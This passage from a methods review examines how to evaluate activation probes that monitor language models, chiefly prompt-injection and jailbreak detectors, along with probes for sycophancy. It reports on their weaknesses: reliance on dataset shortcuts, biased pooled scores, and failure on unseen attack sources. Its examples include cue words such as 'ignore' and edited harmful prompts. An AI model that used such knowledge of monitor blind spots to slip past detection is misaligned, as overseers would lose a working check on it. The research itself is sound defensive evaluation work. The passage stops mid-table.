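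The table shows the results for the four models. The LODO figures are pooled AUROCs, meaning that Fomin computed one AUROC over the scores from all the held-out datasets.

| Model | Cross-validation AUROC | LODO AUROC | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

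(The two scores in the last row actually differ by 16.9 points.) Testing on new prompts from the same sources does not reveal the problem. The Llama probe had an AUROC of 0.997 on the official test splits provided by six of the datasets. Testing on unseen attack types may not reveal it either if the datasets stay the same, as they did in the evaluation of TaskTracker, an earlier probe for prompt injection.

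For three of the models, Fomin chose the layer and token position by their aggregate LODO accuracy, which breaks the rule in *Beyond the Fold*. The choice can matter a good deal, since seven combinations of layer and position on Llama had average accuracies between 71.6% and 82.3%. For Llama, Fomin used the final layer by default, although another layer did slightly better. The LODO scores of the other models may be somewhat too high, in which case their true gaps are larger.

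The gap also varies widely between datasets. For each dataset, the next table compares accuracy on the official test split, where the probe had trained on other prompts from that dataset, with accuracy when the whole dataset was left out of training.

| Dataset | Content | Official test split | LODO | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and hijacked instructions, 50% malicious | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
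| Mosscap | Password extraction, all malicious | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and role-play, 40% malicious | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | Company emails, all benign | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | Prompt injections, 37% malicious | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | Manipulated context, 30% malicious | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracies come from different samples of each dataset, and the Deepset test split has only 116 prompts, so small gaps between them could be sampling error. The large gaps are far bigger than sampling error would produce.

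The result for one model does not predict the result for another. The Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-2B probes both had cross-validated AUROCs above 0.99, but the Llama probe caught 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks without having been trained on that dataset, while the Qwen probe caught none.

### Shortcut or missing coverage

Shortcuts may not explain the whole gap. A held-out dataset may also contain a type of attack that occurs nowhere else, and a probe that uses no shortcuts could fail on it for lack of examples. Mosscap is the only dataset in the benchmark devoted to password extraction, so when Fomin held it out, the probe's training data lost both Mosscap's system prompt and nearly all examples of the attack. We can't tell from the 20.1-point drop how much each loss contributed.

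The result for Enron is easier to attribute to a shortcut. Because all its emails are benign, an accuracy of 82.6% means the probe flagged 17.4% of them, compared with 0.8% on the official test split. Without Enron, most of the emails left in the training set come from LLMail, which contains only attacks, and BIPIA, which is 95% malicious. The probe plausibly learned to treat an email layout as a sign of an attack because the training set had too few benign emails.

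Differences in labelling may also contribute. Jayavibhav has the largest gap in the table, even though half of it is benign and its attack types also occur in other datasets. If its labels follow a different definition of "malicious" from the one used in most of the other datasets, a probe could apply the more common definition correctly and still score lower on Jayavibhav.

One way to study coverage is to hold out a whole category of attacks. In this leave-one-category-out (LOCO) test, Fomin's probe scored 2.6 points lower in aggregate accuracy and 2.8 points lower in pooled AUROC than under LODO. Accuracy changed little in most categories. It went from 70.8% to 69.8% on jailbreaks, from 62.3% to 61.6% on indirect injections, and from 94.2% to 90.5% on benign prompts, but it fell from 71.1% to 44.6% on harmful requests.

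The harmful-request category consists of AdvBench and HarmBench, whose activations are similar. When LODO holds out one of them for testing, the other stays in the training set, so the probe has seen related requests. The fall to 44.6% shows how much this helped. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, training on another dataset from the same category made almost no difference. Either the probe had learned patterns specific to each dataset, or the datasets within a category contain very different attacks.

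LLMail is an exception that missing coverage cannot explain. The probe caught 9.9 points more of the LLMail attacks when Fomin also removed the other injection datasets from training. The probe must have learned something from those datasets that made it worse at detecting LLMail attacks.

Fomin also examined whether the one-class datasets produce the gap. On five mixed datasets, excluding BIPIA, which is 95% malicious, the average accuracy gap was 12.5 points, so the gap also occurs when the test set contains both classes. One-class datasets could still be the cause, because most of the training data came from them. A better test would train only on datasets in which each format occurs with both labels.

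### Pooled scores from different probes

A held-out dataset with only one class has no AUROC of its own, and its accuracy is either the share of attacks flagged or the share of benign prompts not flagged. Eleven of Fomin's 17 datasets have only one class, so the headline figure of 0.912 pools the scores from all 17.

After pooling, many of the pairs compare scores from two different probes. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) warns that this can bias the result badly. Suppose one probe gives its held-out malicious prompt 0.9 and its benign prompt 0.6, while another gives 0.5 and 0.1. Each probe ranks its own pair correctly, so each has an AUROC of 1. In the pooled data, the malicious prompt at 0.5 scores below the benign prompt at 0.6, so only three of the four pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. *Unachievable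 Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* (2012) points out that pooling is safe only if the probes are calibrated to each other.

The error is also systematic, in that malicious test prompts tend to get scores that are too low and benign ones scores that are too high. Holding out a malicious dataset lowers the share of malicious prompts in the remaining training data, which pushes the new probe's scores down. Holding out a benign dataset pushes them up. In Fomin's benchmark, the malicious share of the training data would be about 39% without BIPIA and 52% without Enron.

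Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007), in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, described this bias in small biological datasets. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, show how large it can get when each test set is a single item. On random data, where the AUROC should be 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23. A useless rule that outputs the negative of the average training label scored a perfect 1.0, because holding out a positive item lowers that average and so raises the item's score. They correct the bias by also removing a training item of the opposite class, which keeps the class balance constant across rounds.

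Larger test sets reduce the effect but do not always eliminate it. *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026) classifies people by their eye movements, in one task as native or non-native readers. With shuffled labels and unbalanced folds, the pooled AUROC averaged 0.41. It rose to between 0.48 and 0.49 when the folds had similar class balances.

This bias is probably small in Fomin's results, because the logistic regression weights the two classes equally in every round, whatever their numbers. Austin and colleagues also found that their correction made little difference when a classifier separated the classes well. The broader problem of incomparable scores remains. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) ran LODO on 29 datasets, only seven of which contain both classes. Of the five kinds of probe it compared, an attention probe had the best average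 AUROC across those seven datasets, at 0.918, but came third on their pooled scores, at 0.810.

Some of the score differences between datasets that lower the pooled result would also matter in use. A deployed monitor applies one threshold to all incoming prompts, so a given score needs to mean the same thing whatever the source. In Fomin's results, the best threshold for a held-out dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. But some of the differences in the pooled result come from combining scores from 17 separately trained probes, whereas a monitor uses only one. Cross-validation is much less affected by this because its probes train on nearly identical mixtures. The 8.4-point gap therefore overstates how much worse the probe ranks prompts within a new source, though the published figures aren't enough to calculate by how much.

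An experimenter can avoid the problem by holding out one malicious and one benign dataset together. The same probe then scores both, and the AUROC is well defined. With six all-malicious and five all-benign datasets, this requires training 30 probes, which takes little compute for logistic regression. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* discusses the same idea for single items, where each test set has one positive and one negative.

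Researchers should state whether they pooled or averaged their results. Forman and Scholz, in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, found that papers and software packages calculate cross-validated AUROC in incompatible ways. According to *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), pooling describes performance on a random item, whereas averaging describes performance on a random group. The average over datasets is therefore more relevant to a claim about new sources.

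Error bars should also reflect the variation between sources. Fomin gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the pooled AUROC. That interval treats 105,000 prompts as independent, but they come from only 17 sources, and accuracy across them ranges from 42.8% to 99.6%. The AUROC on a new source could be very different from the pooled 0.912.

### Features that depend on one dataset

To find out which cues the probe had learned, Fomin trained a second probe on SAE features. If wⱼ is the weight of feature j when the probe trains on all datasets, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset i is left out, the feature's retention is

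rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

For example, a feature with a weight of 2.0 on all the data might have a weight of 1.8 without Enron and 0.06 without Jayavibhav. Its ratios are then 0.9 and 0.03, and its retention is the lowest ratio, which is 0.03 if no other dataset gives a lower one. A retention near 1 means that no single dataset is responsible for the weight. A negative retention means that removing some dataset makes the feature predict the opposite class.

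Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. This cut-off flags 14 (28%) of the 50 features with the largest weights on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) on Gemma-3-27B. The percentages depend heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, a cut-off of 0.3 flags 14% and 0.7 flags 56%.

Eight of the 14 features on Llama were active about equally often on malicious and benign prompts, so comparing the two rates would have raised suspicion. The other six were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts and looked like real signs of an attack, but one of them kept only 3% of its weight when Jayavibhav was missing. Datasets with a single class accounted for most of the flagged features, and Mosscap alone accounted for six.

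Not every feature the metric flags is a shortcut. If only one dataset contains attacks through tool outputs, a feature that correctly detects those attacks will lose its weight when that dataset is left out. Weight can also shift between features that carry similar information when the training data change. Fomin found that the stable features separated the classes better and were active at more even rates across datasets, which supports using the metric as a rough filter. But that comparison can't identify a useful feature that occurs in only one dataset.

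A more direct test is to remove the flagged features and see whether leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) performance changes. On Llama, the AUROC averaged over the mixed datasets went from 0.867 to 0.866. It rose by 2.8 points on Deepset and fell by 2.4 points on Jayavibhav. Fomin concludes that other features fill the same role, and explicitly does not claim that the flagged ones cause the gap.

The test was also unlikely to show a large effect. When the dataset that gave a feature its weight is held out, that weight has already shrunk, so removing the feature can only matter in the other rounds. The small change means that deleting 14 features is not a simple fix, but the probe may still rely on the source through many of the SAE's 131,072 features.

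Fomin also uses retention to explain individual alarms, by multiplying each feature's contribution to the score by its retention. This changed the 20 highest-ranked features for 98.1% of 1,000 prompts, but nobody has yet tested whether people find the new explanations more accurate.

### Attempts to remove source information

If recognising the source is the problem, making the sources indistinguishable to the probe might help. Fomin tested seven remedies, six on Llama and one on Gemma. The table shows how each changed aggregate performance under LODO.

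| Remedy | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training, which penalises features that reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weighting prompts by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Giving attack categories equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and benign prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
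| Setting the 22 flagged SAE features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

None of the methods came close to closing the gap. Adversarial training also gave unstable results, gaining 13 points on BIPIA but losing 9 on Mosscap. Fomin did not search all settings, so better tuning might help somewhat.

Reweighting probably won't help much, because it changes how much each prompt counts but can't supply combinations missing from the data. No benign prompt in the benchmark carries Mosscap's system prompt, so that system prompt still predicts an attack perfectly, however the prompts are weighted.

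Removing directions has a different problem. Fomin took the weights of the classifier that names the dataset, extracted their 16 main directions, and subtracted the corresponding part of every activation:

x′ = x − UUᵀx

The columns of U are the 16 directions, scaled to length 1 and at right angles to each other. Removing them raised accuracy on LLMail by 21.4 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Removing 16 random directions changed the aggregate by only 0.02 points on average, so the losses came from removing these particular directions. The 16 directions contained 9.2% of the norm of the weight vector for malicious prompts, compared with 0.4% for random directions.

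Fomin concludes that information about the source and about malice partly overlap. They would overlap even for a probe that had learned only malice, because malice itself helps identify the source in this benchmark. A clearly malicious prompt cannot come from any of the five benign datasets. Removing everything that distinguishes the datasets therefore removes part of what the probe should detect.

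The problem is worst when every source has exactly one label. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to tell whether Qwen3-14B was working on a deductive, inductive or abductive problem (abductive problems ask for the best explanation of an observation). Each type of problem came from its own benchmark. The probe was right 100% of the time. A probe that identified the benchmark was necessarily just as accurate, because the two sets of labels differ only in name.

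Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove the part of each activation that could be predicted from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response. The probe's accuracy fell to 33.5%, about chance, and they concluded that the separation came entirely from the format of the tasks. The regression cannot support this conclusion, because subtracting the average activation of each benchmark also subtracts the average activation of each type of reasoning. A linear probe would therefore drop to chance even if the model represented the types perfectly. Their stronger evidence is that the model's written reasoning matched the intended type in only 42.5% of cases, where chance is 33.3%. Finding out what the probe detects would require deductive, inductive and abductive problems that share the same format.

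## Comparing a probe with text-only classifiers and random labels

A probe's score is hard to interpret without the score of a text-only baseline, a classifier trained on the same labels but given no activations. On Sadhu and colleagues' compliance benchmark, for instance, a classifier given only word counts came close to the probe's AUROC. A control task instead keeps the activations and replaces the labels with random ones.

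### Running a text-only baseline

The usual baseline is a logistic regression on word counts, often with TF-IDF weights (short for term frequency–inverse document frequency), which give rare words more influence. If n of the N training texts contain a word, the word's value in a text is

count in the text × log(N / n)

With 1,000 training prompts, the factor is log 100 (about 4.6) for a word that occurs in 10 of them and log 2 (about 0.7) for a word that occurs in 500. Like a probe, the regression fits one weight per input, but its inputs are words instead of activation coordinates.

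Different baselines pick up different cues, so it is worth running several and comparing the probe with the best of them.

| Baseline | Input to the classifier | Cues it can use | Cues it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format | Number of words, lines, digits and question marks | Long attacks, email layout, code | Wording |
| Word counts or TF-IDF | One value per word or word pair | Vocabulary, stock phrases | Most of the word order |
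| Character runs | One value per run of, say, three to five characters | Spelling, punctuation, parts of words | Links between distant words |
| Sentence embedding | One vector from a separate text encoder | Topic, paraphrases | Details the encoder discards |

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, compared their probes with three text-only classifiers. They study whether a model's activations reveal what a request requires before the model starts its answer. The request may need information from an outside source, some processing of that information, or a change to an outside system, such as a booking. Each requirement is a yes-or-no label with its own probe. The text-only classifiers used TF-IDF on single words and word pairs, the same TF-IDF with character sequences added, and a sentence encoder called E5. They were trained on the same 1,600 requests as the probes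 and evaluated on the same test sets.

For a fair comparison, the baseline has to use the probe's split. If the probe's score comes from leave-one-dataset-out testing, the baseline's score must too, because words that identify a dataset also stop being useful on a new one. The vocabulary and the values of n should come from the training texts only. The baseline should also receive all the text the model had processed up to the activation, including the system prompt and earlier turns. It should be tuned as much as the probe. Choo and colleagues used the same validation data to choose each probe's layer and the character baseline's penalty strength.

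Because both classifiers score the same test items, the error bar should be on the difference in their accuracy. Choo and colleagues calculated the difference between the two methods' correctness on each request, then resampled these differences 10,000 times, keeping related requests together. When two classifiers fail on the same hard items, this gives a much narrower interval than two separate error bars would suggest.

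### What the gap measures

A model computes its activations on a prompt from the prompt. If g stands for the model up to the chosen layer and f for the probe, the probe's score for a text x is

s(x) = f(g(x))

A model and the probe that reads its activations together form a text classifier, though one that needs a lot of compute. A strong enough text-only classifier could therefore match any probe, and the activations cannot hold information about the label that is missing from the text. The model contributes knowledge and processing that make the label easier to read. The gap between the probe and a text-only baseline measures how much easier the label is to read for a simple classifier with a given number of labelled examples. With more examples, a word-based classifier may catch up.

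The results of McKenzie and colleagues show how much depends on the strength of the text classifier. Their probe on Llama-3.3-70B had a mean AUROC of 0.916 on six datasets of high-stakes conversations. When they gave the same model the text and asked it to classify the stakes, it scored 0.929. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe led by 0.887 to 0.877. (Another table in the paper gives 0.970 and 0.916 for what appear to be the same two prompted models, which would put both ahead of their probes.)

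A probe can be more accurate than a prompted model. When Choo and colleagues prompted Llama-3.1-8B to name all three requirements of a request, it was right 68.0% of the time, compared with 94.0% for the probes. But the probes were trained on 1,600 labelled requests, while the prompt contained four examples.

A baseline can match the probe's score while using a different cue. Suppose every malicious prompt in a dataset contains the word "ignore" and no benign prompt does. A TF-IDF classifier will score 100%, and so will a probe that responds only to malicious intent. This dataset therefore provides no evidence that the probe detects more than words. If both classifiers make enough errors, comparing those errors item by item can help show whether they use the same cue, since classifiers that do should tend to fail on the same items.

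A probe that beats a text-only classifier by a wide margin may still rely on a shortcut. Suh and Chang's probe beat a classifier given only the number of turns and words by 34 points at recognising the source dataset, but a probe for malicious prompts should not rely on which dataset a prompt came from.

### How large the gap is in practice

Probes for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth, have the smallest gaps among the studies compared here. For *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) scripted conversations in which a user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, the assistant disagrees, and the user pushes back. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B then wrote the next reply, and GPT-5 judged whether the model had given in. For each model and type of claim, the final dataset has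 500 sycophantic and 500 other replies, with average conversation length balanced between the two groups.

| Model | Type of claim | TF-IDF AUROC | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Factual | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinion | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinion | 0.84 | 0.92 |

Baez and colleagues acknowledge that the Gemma probe may partly rely on wording, but conclude that the activations, particularly in Llama, must hold some structure "not recoverable from text alone". That conclusion is too strong, because GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the text. The TF-IDF classifier also received only the reply, whereas the probe's activation comes after the whole conversation, so the earlier turns may account for part of the gap between them. Each test set had only about 100 conversations, so an AUROC near 0.9 has a standard error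 of about 0.03. Averaging over five random splits reduces the noise, but the gaps of 0.01 to 0.03 could still be chance, while the gap of 0.08 is less likely to be.

The baseline would also help test the paper's main claim, that Llama represents the two types of sycophancy more separately than Gemma does. On Llama, a probe trained on factual claims scored 0.61 on opinions, and one trained on opinions scored 0.70 on factual claims. On Gemma, the scores were 0.91 and 0.87. But each model wrote its own replies, and Llama may use different phrases when it gives in on a fact and on an opinion. Baez and colleagues report TF-IDF scores only within each type. If TF-IDF scores fell just as sharply when the classifier was trained on one type and tested on the other, differences in wording could explain the result. Their steering experiments, which add a sycophancy direction to the activations and observe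 the replies, gave results consistent with the probes. However, they computed those directions from the same replies.

Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education, sorts questions into six levels, from recalling facts to creating something new. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) trained probes to classify 1,128 questions by level, with 188 per level. The probes reached about 90% accuracy, compared with 73% for a text-only classifier using TF-IDF (weighted word counts), 62% for one using sentence embeddings, and 16.7% for chance. TF-IDF achieved about three quarters of the probes' improvement over chance, probably because each level has characteristic verbs, such as "define" and "list" for recall or "design" for creation. Sentence embeddings may have done worse than TF-IDF because they mainly capture the topic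 and blur these verbs.

Raimondi and Gabbrielli found that the probes mostly confused neighbouring levels, while the baselines' errors were more scattered. This suggests that the activations reflect some ordering of the levels. But the probes also confused "apply" with "create", which are not neighbours. Raimondi and Gabbrielli suspect this is because both often use imperative instructions. If so, the probes respond to phrasing too. On Qwen3-4B, accuracy already reached 90% at the second of 36 layers, where the model has done little processing.

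Raimondi and Gabbrielli also tested whether question length differed between levels. They found no significant difference (p = 0.053) and concluded that length was unlikely to drive the results. But the p-value was close to the usual cut-off of 0.05, and training a classifier on length alone would have been a more direct check.

McKenzie and colleagues trained a TF-IDF classifier on the same synthetic conversations as their high-stakes probe. It did far worse than the probe on the evaluation datasets, which come from other sources. One reason may be that they had filtered the training data with a word-count classifier, removing conversations in which words such as "minor" or "trivial" gave away the label. This filter improves the probe's training data, but it also removes much of what a word-based classifier could learn. The probe still responded to single words. It flagged a harmless question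 about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not the same question with the word "emergency" removed.

Choo and colleagues tested their baselines most directly. On their main test set, the Llama probes got all three labels right for 94.0% of requests, compared with 83.3% to 86.0% for the text baselines. They then built a set of 220 requests whose wording suggests a wrong label. One request says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, then asks how many it lists. The title suggests looking up live inventory, but the request already contains the answer. The table gives accuracy on the label that the wording was meant to disguise, for which guessing would give 50%.

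| Disguised label | Requests | Best text baseline | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs an outside source | 77 | 64.9% | 72.7% |
| Needs processing | 70 | 55.7% | 67.1% |
| Changes an outside system | 73 | 79.5% | 97.3% |
| All | 220 | 62.3% | 79.1% |

A different baseline is best in each of the first three rows, but the probes beat them all in every row, so they use information that these baselines can't detect. The misleading wording also affected the probes. Their accuracy fell from 97.3% on the main test set to 72.7% for outside sources and 67.1% for processing. It stayed high only for changes to an outside system, where the annotation rule ties the label to the explicit verbs in the request.

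The misleading requests also show the limits of simple baselines. GPT-5 wrote the requests, and Claude Sonnet 5 screened them by predicting each label from the text without seeing the intended one. A strong text classifier can evidently label such requests, so the text contained the necessary information and the baselines failed because they were too simple to use it.

### Control tasks and selectivity

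Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) to measure how much of a probe's score comes from memorising, which a text-only baseline doesn't show. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) use one to check probes that predict each word's part of speech from SAE features of Llama-3-8B. They assign a random part of speech to every distinct word form, so "dog" might be labelled a preposition wherever it occurs, and train the probe again. A probe can learn these labels by memorising words, but knowledge of grammar doesn't help.

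Selectivity is the difference between the two results:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

Suppose a linear probe gets 95% of the real labels and 60% of the control labels right. A larger neural network gets 96% and 90%. Their selectivities, the differences between the two accuracies, are 35 and 6 points. The network's 96% is weaker evidence about the activations, because a classifier that can learn 90% of arbitrary labels could have memorised most of the real ones too. Lee and Kondor argue for simple probes on similar grounds in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026). A linear probe on 4,096 coordinates has 4,097 adjustable numbers, while a probe that also uses the squares and products of coordinates has about 8.4 million.

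Bondielli and colleagues conclude that memorised word forms do not explain their probes' performance. High selectivity is evidence only against memorisation and does not rule out a shortcut.

Control tasks are harder to design for whole prompts, since a prompt rarely occurs twice. If every prompt gets its own random label, memorising the training labels doesn't help on the test set. The experimenter can instead assign random labels to templates, topics or source datasets and let each appear in both training and test data. Control accuracy then measures how well the probe recognises these groups. It should drop to chance with a grouped split, because no group then appears in both sets.

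### Why a probe can fit random labels

High-dimensional activations let even a linear probe fit arbitrary labels on its training texts. Let X be a matrix with one row for each of n texts, containing its activation and a final 1 for the offset, and let y be any list of n labels coded as +1 and −1. If no row of X is a combination of the others, the equation

Xv = y

has a solution v for every possible y. The entries of v are the weights and offset of a linear probe that classifies every training text correctly, whatever the labels mean. With d coordinates per activation, the rows can only be independent in this way if n is at most d + 1. A probe with 4,096 inputs can therefore fit any labels on up to 4,097 texts, as long as there are no duplicates or other exact dependencies.

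The same thing happens with points on a sheet of paper, where d is 2. If three points don't lie on one line, a straight line can separate them under any of their eight possible labellings. For four points, no three of them on a line, it can do so for 14 of the 16 labellings. Cover proved in 1965 that exactly half of all labellings are separable when there are 2(d + 1) points with no special alignment. For 4,096 coordinates, that is 8,194 texts.

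Perfect accuracy on the training data is therefore no evidence that activations encode a concept. Choo and colleagues' 1,600 training requests are well below the limit for Llama's 4,096 coordinates. A penalty on large weights may prevent a perfect fit, but only testing on new texts can show whether the probe's rule holds beyond the training set. Text baselines have the same weakness, since a TF-IDF table with word pairs usually has more columns than texts.

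### Shuffled labels

For a shuffled-label test, the experimenter randomly reassigns the labels across all texts, reruns the whole procedure and records the test score. After B shuffles, of which k score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (1 + B)

If none of 200 shuffles matches the test accuracy obtained with the real labels, the p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. Shuffled labels, unlike those of a control task, follow no rule that links training and test texts, so test accuracy should average close to chance. If it averages well above chance, the procedure is leaking information.

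A random-label test can reveal that an experimenter selected features using all the data, but only if they repeat the selection after each shuffle. It won't reveal duplicates if the labels are shuffled between rows, because two copies of a prompt will usually get unrelated labels. If all copies or variants of an item have the same label, the experimenter can shuffle labels between items instead, so that the copies and variants still share a label.

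A significant result on a shuffled-label test shows only that the activations and labels are related. Since any shortcut creates such a relation, nearly every probe in a badly built benchmark will pass. A stricter version shuffles labels only among texts that share the suspected cue, such as prompts from the same dataset or of similar length. The cue then predicts the shuffled labels as well as the real ones, so only other information in the activations can make the probe score clearly higher on the real labels. If every dataset in a benchmark has a single label, shuffling within datasets leaves the labels unchanged.

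### Testing for information beyond a baseline

*Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (Liang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) shows that a classifier given the baseline's features plus the internal signal can do better on test data than one given only the baseline's features, even when the signal adds no information. Some researchers make this comparison and conclude from a better result that the signal does add information.

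Their simplest example has a baseline feature O that takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and an added feature R = O². The probability of a positive label depends only on O², so it is the same at −1 and 1. A logistic regression on O can do no better than a constant prediction, because a straight line cannot rise on both sides of zero. Adding R makes the prediction optimal and reduces the average loss by 0.0257 nats, yet R adds no information, because O determines it. Activations are likewise computed from the prompt, so a gain from adding them to word counts shows that they make information easier to use, not that the text lacked it.

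#### The exact-null audit

Liang and colleagues then measured how often such comparisons show a false gain. They worked with image classifiers, not language models, and their probes had to predict whether the classifier's answer was correct. The baseline was the classifier's output, such as its confidence in its top answer. The added signal was routing, the internal values that control how the network processes an image, such as which parts of the network handle it.

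Liang and colleagues created a case in which routing could not help by keeping the real outputs and routing values but replacing the correctness labels. They used half of the data to fit a formula that predicts correctness from confidence, then used the formula to draw random labels for the other half. Because the new labels depend on confidence alone, any reported benefit from routing is a false positive.

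The comparison counted a gain when the 95% intervals for two measures of prediction error were both above zero. With confidence as the baseline, a small neural network showed a gain in 308 of 600 evaluations, while a linear probe showed none. Across all four versions of the baseline features, the network produced 528 false gains in 1,920 evaluations. Two controls that compared the real routing values with shuffled ones also failed, with 308 and 293 false gains.

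The cause was a default setting in the training software, which saved the version of the network with the best validation accuracy. The comparison used log loss, which depends on the predicted probabilities, and two versions can make the same yes-or-no decisions with very different probabilities.

To confirm this, Liang and colleagues trained each network once, for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), and picked two versions from the same run, one by accuracy and one by log loss. Picking by accuracy produced a gain in 50 of 120 evaluations, and picking by log loss produced none. The baseline network's accuracy peaked at epoch 18 on average, while its log loss was lowest at epoch 56. For the network with routing, the two averages were 37 and 42. Routing seemed to help largely because picking by accuracy took the baseline from too early in its training. In a separate implementation,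 there were 83 false gains when picking by accuracy and none when picking by log loss. Replacing the routing values with random noise gave 80 and 0, so even meaningless inputs appeared to help under accuracy. Switching to log loss throughout removed all 528 false gains. A poorly tuned text baseline could make a probe look better in the same way.

#### A conditional permutation test

The corrected comparison missed small effects. Liang and colleagues added an artificial routing signal worth about 0.005 nats and ran 20 trials in each of two settings. The corrected comparison never detected the signal. A conditional permutation test detected it in 11 trials in one setting and 10 in the other, with one false alarm across both settings.

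This test checks whether the real routing values predict the labels better than plausible substitutes do. Liang and colleagues first estimated which routing values tend to go with which outputs, without using the labels. They then reassigned the routing values among the images 79 times, favouring assignments that were likely under this estimate, and refitted the probe each time. The p-value formula is the same as for shuffled labels, with B = 79. If the estimate is right, the false positive rate has a guaranteed upper limit. With their estimate, the test gave 59 false positives in 3,840 evaluations.

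On the real correctness labels, the test found evidence in 12 of 176 combinations of model family, probe and baseline features. Eight of the 12 held up under two other estimates of the relation between outputs and routing. None of the 176 also met an additional criterion, which required routing to beat random noise. Individual results were fragile too. When Liang and colleagues doubled the length of the sampling procedure for one case, 9 of 16 p-values moved by more than the one step they had allowed.

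For language-model probes, the test can't condition on the full text, because the text determines the activation and leaves nothing to reassign. It can condition on a few summaries of the text, such as length, source and the score of a text classifier, and then shuffle activations among texts with similar summaries.

#### What to report

Liang and colleagues recommend reporting four things, though they don't claim that doing so guarantees a correct conclusion. Applied to a comparison between a probe and a text baseline, they are:

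1. **Fitting and selection.** The training loss, the validation measure and the rule for choosing the final version of both classifiers. The selection measure should be a proper score such as log loss, which rewards accurate probabilities, and the experimenter should choose it in advance.
2. **The reference.** What the experimenter shuffled, and which relations the shuffle preserved. For a trained probe, every shuffled version must go through the same fitting and selection as the real one.
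3. **The inputs.** Exactly what each classifier received. In the sycophancy study, this means stating that TF-IDF read only the reply.
4. **Error rates of the whole decision rule.** How often it reports a gain when there is none, and how often it detects an effect of a size that matters. A rule that requires success on several measures or random seeds needs its own test, because the error rates of its parts do not determine those of the whole.

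## Editing the test text to separate the cue from the meaning

A text-only classifier can match a probe's score without relying on the same cue. To find out what the probe responds to, an experimenter can edit the test prompts so that the suspected cue and the meaning no longer occur together, then check which of the two the probe's output follows.

### Two kinds of edit

One kind of edit changes the meaning of a text but keeps its form. For example, "How to make a bomb" becomes "How to make a bread", which has the same structure and length but is harmless. The correct label changes, so a sound probe should flag only the original. The other kind paraphrases the text, adds typos or changes the style without altering the meaning or the correct label, so the probe's decision should stay the same.

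Editing the text changes a linear probe's score by w · (x′ − x), where w is the probe's weight vector and x and x′ are the activations for the original and edited text. This change should be large and negative when the edit replaces "bomb" with "bread", and close to zero when it only paraphrases. Almost any edit moves the activation somewhat, so it helps to compare the change in score with the change from a neutral edit of the same size, such as replacing "make" with "build".

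Each edit can only expose reliance on certain cues.

| Edit to a malicious prompt | What stays the same | Correct label afterwards | Cue that makes a probe fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| "make a bomb" to "make a bread" | Sentence pattern | Benign | Sentence pattern |
| "kill a person" to "kill a Python process" | Alarming word | Benign | Alarming word |
| Paraphrase | Meaning | Malicious | Sentence pattern or exact wording |
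| Typos | Meaning and most of the text | Malicious | Spelling or punctuation |

A probe that detects only the word "bomb" passes the first test, because the word disappears together with the harmful meaning. A probe that flags everything passes both meaning-preserving tests in the table. Experimenters therefore need to use both kinds of edit and apply the meaning-preserving ones to benign prompts as well.

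### Harmless prompts in a harmful form

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of edit to test probes for malicious prompts. Their main probe is a support vector machine, a classifier that fits the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. It reads the final layer at the last token of the prompt. Each training set combined one malicious dataset with one benign dataset, so a prompt's source fully determined its label. On held-out prompts from the same two datasets, accuracy was above 98% in every combination.

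They then tested on datasets not used in training. The benign training prompts came from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and the malicious ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The table gives the accuracy for three of the seven models.

| Model | Malicious training set | Same sources | Dolly (benign) | HarmBench (malicious) | AdvBench (malicious) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
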